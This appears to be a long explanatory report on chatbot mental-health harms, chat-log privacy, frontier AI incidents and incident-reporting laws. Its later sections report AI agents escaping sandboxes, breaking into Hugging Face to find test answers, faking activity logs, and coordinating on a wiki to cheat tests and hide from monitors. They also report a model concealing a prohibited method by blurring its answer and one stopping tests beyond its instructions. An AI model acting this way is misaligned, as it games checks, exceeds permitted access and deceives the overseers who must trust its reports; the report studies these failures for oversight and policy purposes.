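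A user can appear in more than one row, so the total is between 1.2 million and about 3 million people a week. If the percentages were the same in September 2026, when OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users, the figures would be 840,000 in the first row and 1.8 million in each of the others. But the models and their users have changed, so the percentages may well have changed too.

The table shows how many people were in a position where a bad answer could do great damage, not how many were harmed by ChatGPT. Many would have been suicidal or psychotic without it, and some probably received good advice.

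To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of each problem, had outside mental health experts review its definitions, and used a detection system to search real conversations for the signs. It warned that small changes in method could change the results a lot because the signs are rare. The system also can't catch a useful share of the real cases without raising some false alarms.

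Suppose 0.10% of users really show signs of suicidal planning, and the system catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags six in every 10,000 other users. It would flag 0.15% of all users, the same as OpenAI's figure, but 40% of those flags would be false alarms. OpenAI did not publish the error rates that outsiders would need to correct its figure, or say whether it had already corrected it.

Outsiders would struggle to produce their own estimate. Researchers would need a random sample of about 137,000 users, containing about 96 cases, to measure a rate of 0.07% to within a fifth of its value. Volunteers who donate their conversations are not a random sample, and people in a crisis are probably less likely to volunteer.

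It is even harder to work out how often ChatGPT responded badly. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had reduced the rate of unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm by 65% in real use, but did not give the rate itself. If 10% of the 1.2 million people had received such a reply in a week before the update, the number would have fallen from 120,000 to 42,000, but if only 1% had, it would have fallen from 12,000 to 4,200.

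OpenAI published scores from more than 1,000 test conversations about self-harm and suicide, in which the new model replied satisfactorily 91% of the time and the previous one 77%. OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that the error rates do not represent average use. The clinicians who graded replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so even experts who could read the whole conversation would often disagree about whether it contained a failure.

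### The case for confidentiality

Secrecy protects users as well as companies. A person may tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, abuse at home or an illness because nobody they know will find out. If they expected a parent, an employer or the police to read the conversation, some would say nothing and miss any good advice the chatbot might have given. Conversations also contain other people's secrets, which those people never agreed to share.

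Shared links can easily make private conversations public. When users created a link to a conversation, OpenAI let them tick a box that allowed search engines to find it. At the end of July 2025, Fast Company reported that a Google search turned up nearly 4,500 of these conversations, some about mental health and other intimate subjects. The links were anonymous, but people often type identifying details. OpenAI removed the option within about a day, saying it gave people too many chances to share things by accident, and began working with search engines to remove the pages.

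Removing these conversations was right, because a ticked box is poor evidence that someone meant to make a breakdown public. But it also makes research harder. The Wall Street Journal's analysis, which appeared about a week later, relied on conversations that users had put online. With fewer public conversations, reporters are less likely to find the next pattern of this kind.

Closer monitoring by the company raises similar problems. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two users have proposed a class action alleging that outside contractors read millions of ChatGPT conversations without users' consent. Human reviewers can catch dangerous replies that software misses, but this means letting strangers read users' private conversations.

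Reporting people to the authorities is even more intrusive. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. In the invented false-alarm example, reporting everyone the system flagged would give the police the names of 480,000 people a week who had shown no sign of planning suicide. Careful human review would reduce that number, but staff would have to read the private conversations of all 1.2 million. The argument for reporting is much stronger when a user seems to be planning to kill other people, as in the Tumbler Ridge case, because those people have no say in whether the conversation stays private.

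### Who can get the logs?

After a death, relatives may know that a conversation took place but be unable to read it. The Habib family told reporters that they spent three months without information while Lebanon's security forces investigated Mathias's devices. In Suzanne Adams's case, the conversations were in her son's account, and she may never have used ChatGPT herself. According to her estate's lawsuit, OpenAI had declined to hand over the full history, the Associated Press reported in December 2025. The public videos did not show Soelberg and the chatbot discussing the killing, so the missing conversations could support either side.

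OpenAI's concern about privacy is reasonable. A dead user may have had good reasons for keeping a conversation from the family, and a company that released logs to any relative who asked would sometimes reveal a secret to a relative the user feared. But OpenAI is also the defendant, and if it alone decides what to release, it controls the main evidence against itself.

A court can order a company to disclose a conversation without making it public. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, saying that she was in danger from her ex-boyfriend and that he would use ChatGPT to plan violence. Her lawyers' *Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026) asked the court to make the company preserve and produce his complete chat logs and warn anyone else the logs showed to be at risk. According to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, the judge kept the man's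 account locked and gave OpenAI until 17 April, eight days after she had sued, to provide the logs to her legal team, who could then search them for threats.

State governments can also seek records, without waiting for a grieving family to come forward. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that it had made unfounded claims of safety while ChatGPT encouraged delusions and failed to discourage suicide. Florida had brought a similar case in June, so courts in nine states will consider many of the same claims (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

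Individual logs still would not show how common the harm is, so researchers need a large sample of conversations with identifying details removed. There is a precedent in a copyright dispute, where federal judges ordered OpenAI to give news publishers 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations despite its privacy objections. If one conversation in 2,000 contained signs of suicidal thoughts, a sample of that size would include about 10,000 such conversations. A detailed account of somebody's life can identify them even without their name, so researchers would probably have to work on secure computers and publish only totals.

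### Why others cannot repeat the conversation

Strangers can check a report of a bad pizza recipe by asking the chatbot the same question. That rarely works for a conversation lasting weeks, because each reply depends on what came before. Suppose a tester sends the same 100 messages as the original user, and each reply has a 90% chance of taking the conversation in the same direction. The chance that all 100 do is about one in 38,000. The tester's messages would also soon stop making sense, because the user wrote them in answer to different replies.

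Short tests can be falsely reassuring as well. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most*, published the day the Raines sued, that its safeguards could break down in long conversations and that its filters sometimes failed to block content because they rated it as less severe than it was. Someone who typed one alarming sentence into a new chat might see a helpline number and conclude that the family's account was false. By October OpenAI estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a new set of difficult long conversations, but outsiders could not check this result without the same conversations.

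A chatbot's responses can also depend on what it remembers from earlier chats. The plaintiffs in the California cases allege that ChatGPT encouraged psychological dependence by storing intimate details from earlier conversations, flattering users and adopting human-like mannerisms. A tester with a new account lacks that history, and so may not be able to reproduce the failure even with the full text of the fatal conversation.

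Cha, who wants users to help audit personalised chatbots, says these are harder to check than older personalised services because a chatbot's history with a user changes the whole range of things it might write. A film service chooses from a fixed list, so an auditor can compare what different people see. But Cha limits the argument to harms that users can identify themselves, so it does little to help someone who believes the chatbot has revealed a conspiracy.

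A friend or relative may be more likely to notice a problem, but only if the user shows them the conversation. The company can look for warning signs across a user's chats, as OpenAI now does in some cases. OpenAI describes recognising risk that only becomes clear over time as a difficult, long-term challenge, because the signs can be subtle and scattered through ordinary messages. Collecting more of a user's history would help the company find these signs, but would also expose more to strangers if the records leaked.

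An expert with the complete log can try to reconstruct one step of the conversation by giving the model everything before the disputed reply and having it continue many times. This would show whether the reply was rare or typical for the model. The test also needs the original model, the system prompt and the user's stored memories, with no safety routing to a different model. ChatGPT no longer offers GPT-4o, the model at issue in the Raine case, so a member of the public who reads the transcript today can't reconstruct even one step in ChatGPT.

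## Whether consumer chatbots reveal frontier risks

Developers usually run their most capable models internally before releasing them. The failures that users expose in public chatbots therefore reveal frontier risks only if those chatbots behave enough like the internal models.

### The case for learning from public use

A developer that has spent heavily on training a model earns the money back by selling access, so it has good reason to release that model, or a closely related one, to the public. Hundreds of millions of people then use it in ways that no tester imagined. If the model has a dangerous tendency, some of them will encounter a mild version early on and post about it. Once outsiders have caught a company hiding one failure, the company knows they may catch another, so it has reason to disclose failures before outsiders find them.

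OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* defends much of this argument. The company once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive as a sudden leap, but now expects a series of steadily more useful systems. If each system resembles the last, developers can learn how to make the next one safe by watching people use the current one. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment, and argues that gradual release also gives society time to adapt.

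Real use finds problems that tests miss. Users noticed the flattery in GPT-4o within days of an update that had passed OpenAI's tests. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026. In about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, it found signs that the model was privately considering whether it was being tested. Ordinary users' requests probably look less like tests to a model.

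OpenAI qualifies the argument by calling lessons from earlier models useful but not definitive for later ones. If a model becomes too risky, OpenAI may restrict it to trusted users, or keep it private and release only tools it has developed. Either choice would leave the public with less to observe just as the risks grew.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected to the company's account for another reason. Fortune (2025) reports that he accused OpenAI of rewriting its own history and thought the account tilted the company towards releasing models unless it had overwhelming evidence of immediate danger. His objection is about who should carry the burden of proof before a release, so a person could accept it and still think that public use teaches us something.

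### Stronger models with fewer restrictions

The public often gets the most capable models late. Anthropic decided in April 2026 not to offer Mythos Preview to the general public because it was so good at hacking. The first publicly available model of that class, Claude Fable 5, came out in June. Interconnects estimates that more than two months passed between the end of training and public release, using the launch of the earlier Mythos model as what it calls an imperfect measure. Anything users learned from Fable 5 came too late to warn anyone about Anthropic's internal use of Mythos Preview that spring. Understanding AI describes Fable 5's hacking ability as equal to that of Mythos, but filters kept users from seeing it.

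Some internal models are never meant for the public. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a serious incident in July 2026 for which one of these models was mainly responsible. OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, and had confined them to sandboxes, isolated computers that were supposed to have no internet access. AI agents running on the models got onto the internet anyway and broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, largely to find the answers to their test.

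The agents were working without many of the safeguards in OpenAI's products. After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure during such exercises. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software. So even if OpenAI had put the same model into ChatGPT, users would have seen a much better-behaved system than the one the company's researchers were running.

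METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that testing a model before public release is not enough. Such testing suits cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them, but an AI model can cause harm while it is still inside the company.

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR was given access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including their raw reasoning traces, and to private information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it very hard to stop.

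The assessment ended on 16 March. On 12 May, an OpenAI agent left the first known message on the improvised message board that agents later used to coordinate the Hugging Face attack.

METR's report contains evidence that chatbot users cannot supply, but it depended on the companies' voluntary cooperation. Any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its private information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. Companies could also remove private details, and METR noted the removals only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions.

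### What chat users cannot try

A huge audience could make up for a hundredfold reduction if users gave chatbots the same kind of work, but few do. The hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had answered correctly before the incident. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among those 198. The agents most involved had also reasoned at enormous length, and they could share their discoveries because separate tests used the same internal software service. A user asking about dinner doesn't give a chatbot an impossible task, days to work on it or a server where it can communicate with other agents.

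Programmers who use AI agents come closer to these conditions. The thousands of public complaints about agents that cheat or destroy files are the best evidence for the optimistic case, because they describe a similar tendency to finish the job by forbidden means. Anyone who read them in the spring of 2026 had some reason to expect trouble from stronger models, but could not have learned from them how far such a model would go on a company's internal network.

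Measuring dangerous abilities also takes equipment and expertise. Outside testers found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on a simulated corporate network, a job they estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. It failed on a simulated industrial system, and it found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox. It kept improving as the testers gave it more time, so an amateur's brief trial would have underestimated it. An amateur without a practice network would also have to commit a crime by attacking a real one.

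Professional testers can find failures that users have no safe way to look for. In a test that began on 25 July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute let models operate on networks built to resemble real ones. OpenAI reports that the institute identified 19 events in which models went beyond the permitted scope. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another developer's models.

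Outsiders have even more trouble telling whether AI is speeding up its own development, because they can see that a new model is better but not whether a person or a model had the ideas behind it. Anthropic surveyed its technical staff, who estimated that, on average, they were about four times as productive with Mythos Preview as they would be without AI. The company estimated that this made overall progress less than twice as fast, partly because research also needs computing power. Its measurements of the models' abilities did show faster improvement, which it attributed to discoveries by human researchers. Anthropic acknowledged that this was the evidence it could least substantiate publicly, because the details were sensitive.

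Publishing a dangerous answer has the same drawback as publishing a jailbreak, because a screenshot of working weapon instructions spreads them. It is safer to tell the maker privately, as OpenAI did after its agents exploited a flaw in another company's software.

### Incidents that only the developers disclosed

In its system card for Mythos Preview, published on 7 April 2026, Anthropic disclosed a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all involving earlier versions of the model.

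In one test, a simulated user told the model to escape from a secured computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites without being asked. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1613* (2026), the editors did not create an entry for this until 30 July, almost four months after Anthropic disclosed it. They explain that press coverage had mostly concerned the model's hacking abilities.

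In another case, an early version of the model accidentally obtained the exact answer to an estimation question by a prohibited method. It did not admit this, and in its reasoning it decided to make sure its final answer was not too accurate. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts, and none by the final version.

A third incident was a clumsy accident by comparison. A researcher asked the model to stop one test that was no longer useful, and it stopped every similar test that anyone at the company was running, despite warnings to be careful.

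Anthropic had tried to catch such problems before giving staff wide access, keeping the model out of its internal programming tools for 24 hours while specialists ran about a dozen sets of checks. They found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored internal use. Outside partners who tried the model on a small scale reported no serious incidents of this kind. Problems emerged in real use that the tests had missed, which is consistent with OpenAI's argument, but the users were employees and the company was reading the records.

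OpenAI had a similar experience with a model built to work alone for very long periods. In May 2026 the model disproved Paul Erdős's famous conjecture about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. The public saw the proof, but learned only two months later, from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), that the model had also repeatedly worked around restrictions during internal use and that the company had suspended access to it.

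In one case, OpenAI gave the model a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to an internal channel. The contest's instructions said to post them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, then posted its results on GitHub. In a different task, it disguised a login credential to get past a scanner that had blocked it. OpenAI turned such failures into new tests, added a monitor that follows a whole session, and restored limited access.

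Other contestants saw the model's method in its public contest entry before OpenAI closed the entry, and several record-setting entries cite it. The entry showed a clever idea but not that the model had broken out of a sandbox to share it, so people had no way to recognise the failure even though it had reached the public internet.

A developer's silence is poor evidence that it has had no failures. In late July 2026, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed failures to contain their models, and warned that other developers might have had some too. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Meta disclosed a similar breakout within days of OpenAI's.

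### Whether getting caught makes a company candid

Hugging Face detected the July attack itself and announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. In August it published a detailed technical report, acknowledging that one of its teams had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May. The admission was embarrassing, and an outsider would probably have struggled to extract it.

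OpenAI also volunteered a warning about a model the public had not yet used. Fortune (2026) reports that in August the company announced that its Astra model had reached a critical safety threshold for cyberattacks, and that it had paused some internal work on the model.

OpenAI was much less open about a German website. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI's agents spent about two months using DseWiki, a nearly dormant programming wiki, to exchange tips on cheating in their tests and hiding from human monitors. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, found more than 15,000 edits by agents. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI.

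OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it on 4 September, nine days after the company published its account of the Hugging Face attack. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers pressured anyone, but did not say when it had learned of the wiki. It said it regarded the episode as misalignment (behaviour that departs from what people intended), similar to cases it had already shared. It added that the industry had no standard for reporting such cases.

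Five days later, researchers had linked the agents to at least 12 more websites, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*. On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company also introduced a process for reporting safety problems internally.

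OpenAI promised the framework in its response to the wiki story, which is fairly good evidence that exposure leads to disclosure. But the Hugging Face attack had already brought intense scrutiny in July, and if the employees' account is right, that was not enough to make the company disclose the wiki.

Chatbot users didn't catch these agents either. Hugging Face had security logs, and anyone could read the wiki's edit history. The agents became visible because they left OpenAI's network, whereas an agent that sabotages a test or hides its work inside the company leaves nothing for outsiders to find. Even people whose own data is involved may not notice. The AI Incident Database lists a September incident in which OpenAI agents reportedly posted ChatGPT users' images to outside hosts in 53 instances, and those users' chats would have given them no obvious sign of it.

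OpenAI let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face attack, within limits. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had discovered the message board and 700 had joined the attack, Mission Local reports. OpenAI restricted them to the period from 26 June to 13 July. They also agreed not to examine how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem, so their report can't show what OpenAI's leaders knew in May. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups depend on OpenAI for access and want to stay on good terms with it.

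### Whether scandals help or distract

A scandal over a consumer chatbot might still reduce frontier risks indirectly, by leading journalists and lawmakers to ask about things they can't see. It might also increase those risks, if a company moves its safety staff onto embarrassing answers and neglects dangers that don't appear in users' chats.

Some evidence supports the helpful effect. The GPT-4o affair led OpenAI to promise stricter release rules, and Grok's praise of Hitler led American legislators to ask xAI about its internal tests. The Hugging Face attack had larger consequences. California's attorney general opened an investigation, and 15 states demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed a stricter California bill in 2024, asked the state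 to strengthen the law that replaced it. But the attack was itself a frontier failure, so it is weak evidence of what happens after a chatbot says something foolish.

The idea that scandals distract companies is mostly conjecture. OpenAI's safeguards protected its products better than they protected its internal tests, as we would expect if public embarrassment drove its priorities. But OpenAI had deliberately switched off the hacking filters for those tests, because they would have stopped it from measuring what the models could do.

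The lack of monitoring on the hacking tests is harder to excuse, because OpenAI was already running software that reads reasoning traces on most internal use of its coding agents and on many of its training runs. It estimates that the system it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This was a serious gap, but nothing published links it to worries about public relations. To test for such a link, we would need to know how companies divided their safety staff and computing power before and after each scandal.

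Public attention has not stopped companies from weakening their commitments. KQED cites a 2026 review by the Future of Life Institute, which found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development as they approached certain dangers.

### What reporting laws add

A legal duty to report can cover failures that no user sees, because it applies to the company that knows about them. California, New York and the European Union have each created such a duty, although New York's does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

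| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Certain deaths, injuries and catastrophic harms; some deception of the developer by its model | The same definition as California's | Serious incidents involving models that pose systemic risks |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | From 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
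| Internal use | Covered; large developers also submit summaries of their own risk assessments | The definition does not require public release | Less clear for models that never reach the market |
| What the public receives | Anonymised totals once a year | An annual report from a new state office | No automatic publication of reports |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Signed in December 2025, not yet in effect | Duties since August 2025; enforcement powers since August 2026 |

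SB 53 applies to models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and places heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*. A developer that learned to train equally capable models with less computing could fall below the computing threshold. The law firm O'Melveny notes that penalties can reach $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

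Three of the four parts of California's definition of a critical safety incident require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. It applies only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that New York and Illinois use the identical definition.

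The Hugging Face attack was the first prominent test of this wording. On 10 August an official from California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold". KQED had reported that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking in a sandbox, not deception of its own staff, so the exclusion arguably did not apply. They thought the requirement of increased catastrophic risk was the hardest to meet, and they were unsure whether the agents had deceived anyone. The outside investigators' report, published on 26 August, found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which makes deception much easier to argue.

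That sequence shows a weakness in the definition, because officials may need a detailed report to decide whether an incident involved deception or a higher risk of catastrophe, but the law gives them one only if it did. Arnold and Llerena propose that developers report whatever is most likely to change the government's understanding of the risks, including unexpected behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and also considers how to handle near misses.

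SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, which is information that users' screenshots could not provide. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the state's guide to reporting, says they must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a law sets no minimum standard for such assessments, a developer has an incentive to do them less thoroughly, or not at all.

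The public will see very little of this, because the law exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from public records requests, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. The state must publish only anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed, and its first report is due on 1 January 2027. There is a good reason for this secrecy, since a detailed report could help an attacker or reveal trade secrets. But a company can obey the law in full while its customers learn nothing about a particular failure. In August the chair of the state assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying at all.

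SB 53 also makes large developers publish their safety frameworks, which gives outsiders something to check. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also operate independently for long periods. Anyone can read the framework and judge which interpretation is better, but outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's tests to know whether the model lacked that ability.

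New York's law will give developers less time than California's. The version Governor Kathy Hochul announced when she signed it in December 2025 includes the 72-hour deadline and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. But the law shares California's definition, so the shorter deadline would not have helped with an incident that fell outside it.

The European rules cover a wider range of harms. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, and a code of practice that OpenAI has signed sets the deadlines. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Reports go to the EU's AI Office and national authorities. The Act's duties apply to models that a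 company places on the European market, so it is debatable whether they cover a model that the company uses only internally.

OpenAI sent the European Commission a report about the German wiki. Two members of the US Congress had written to the company after the Hugging Face attack to ask about similar cases, and one of them said the company had refused to answer. The contrast suggests that a legal duty can make a company disclose information it would not give voluntarily. However, the Commission would not say when the report arrived, so OpenAI may have sent it only after the press had the story. The Next Web doubts that the episode fits any of the code's categories cleanly, since the agents filled a dormant website with messages but caused no obvious breach or serious harm.

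California also accepts confidential reports from members of the public. DseWiki's moderators were deleting the agents' pages in June, three months before Reuters reported the story, and many of the account names pointed to OpenAI. The moderators could have told the state if they had known about its reporting portal and realised they were looking at an AI safety incident.
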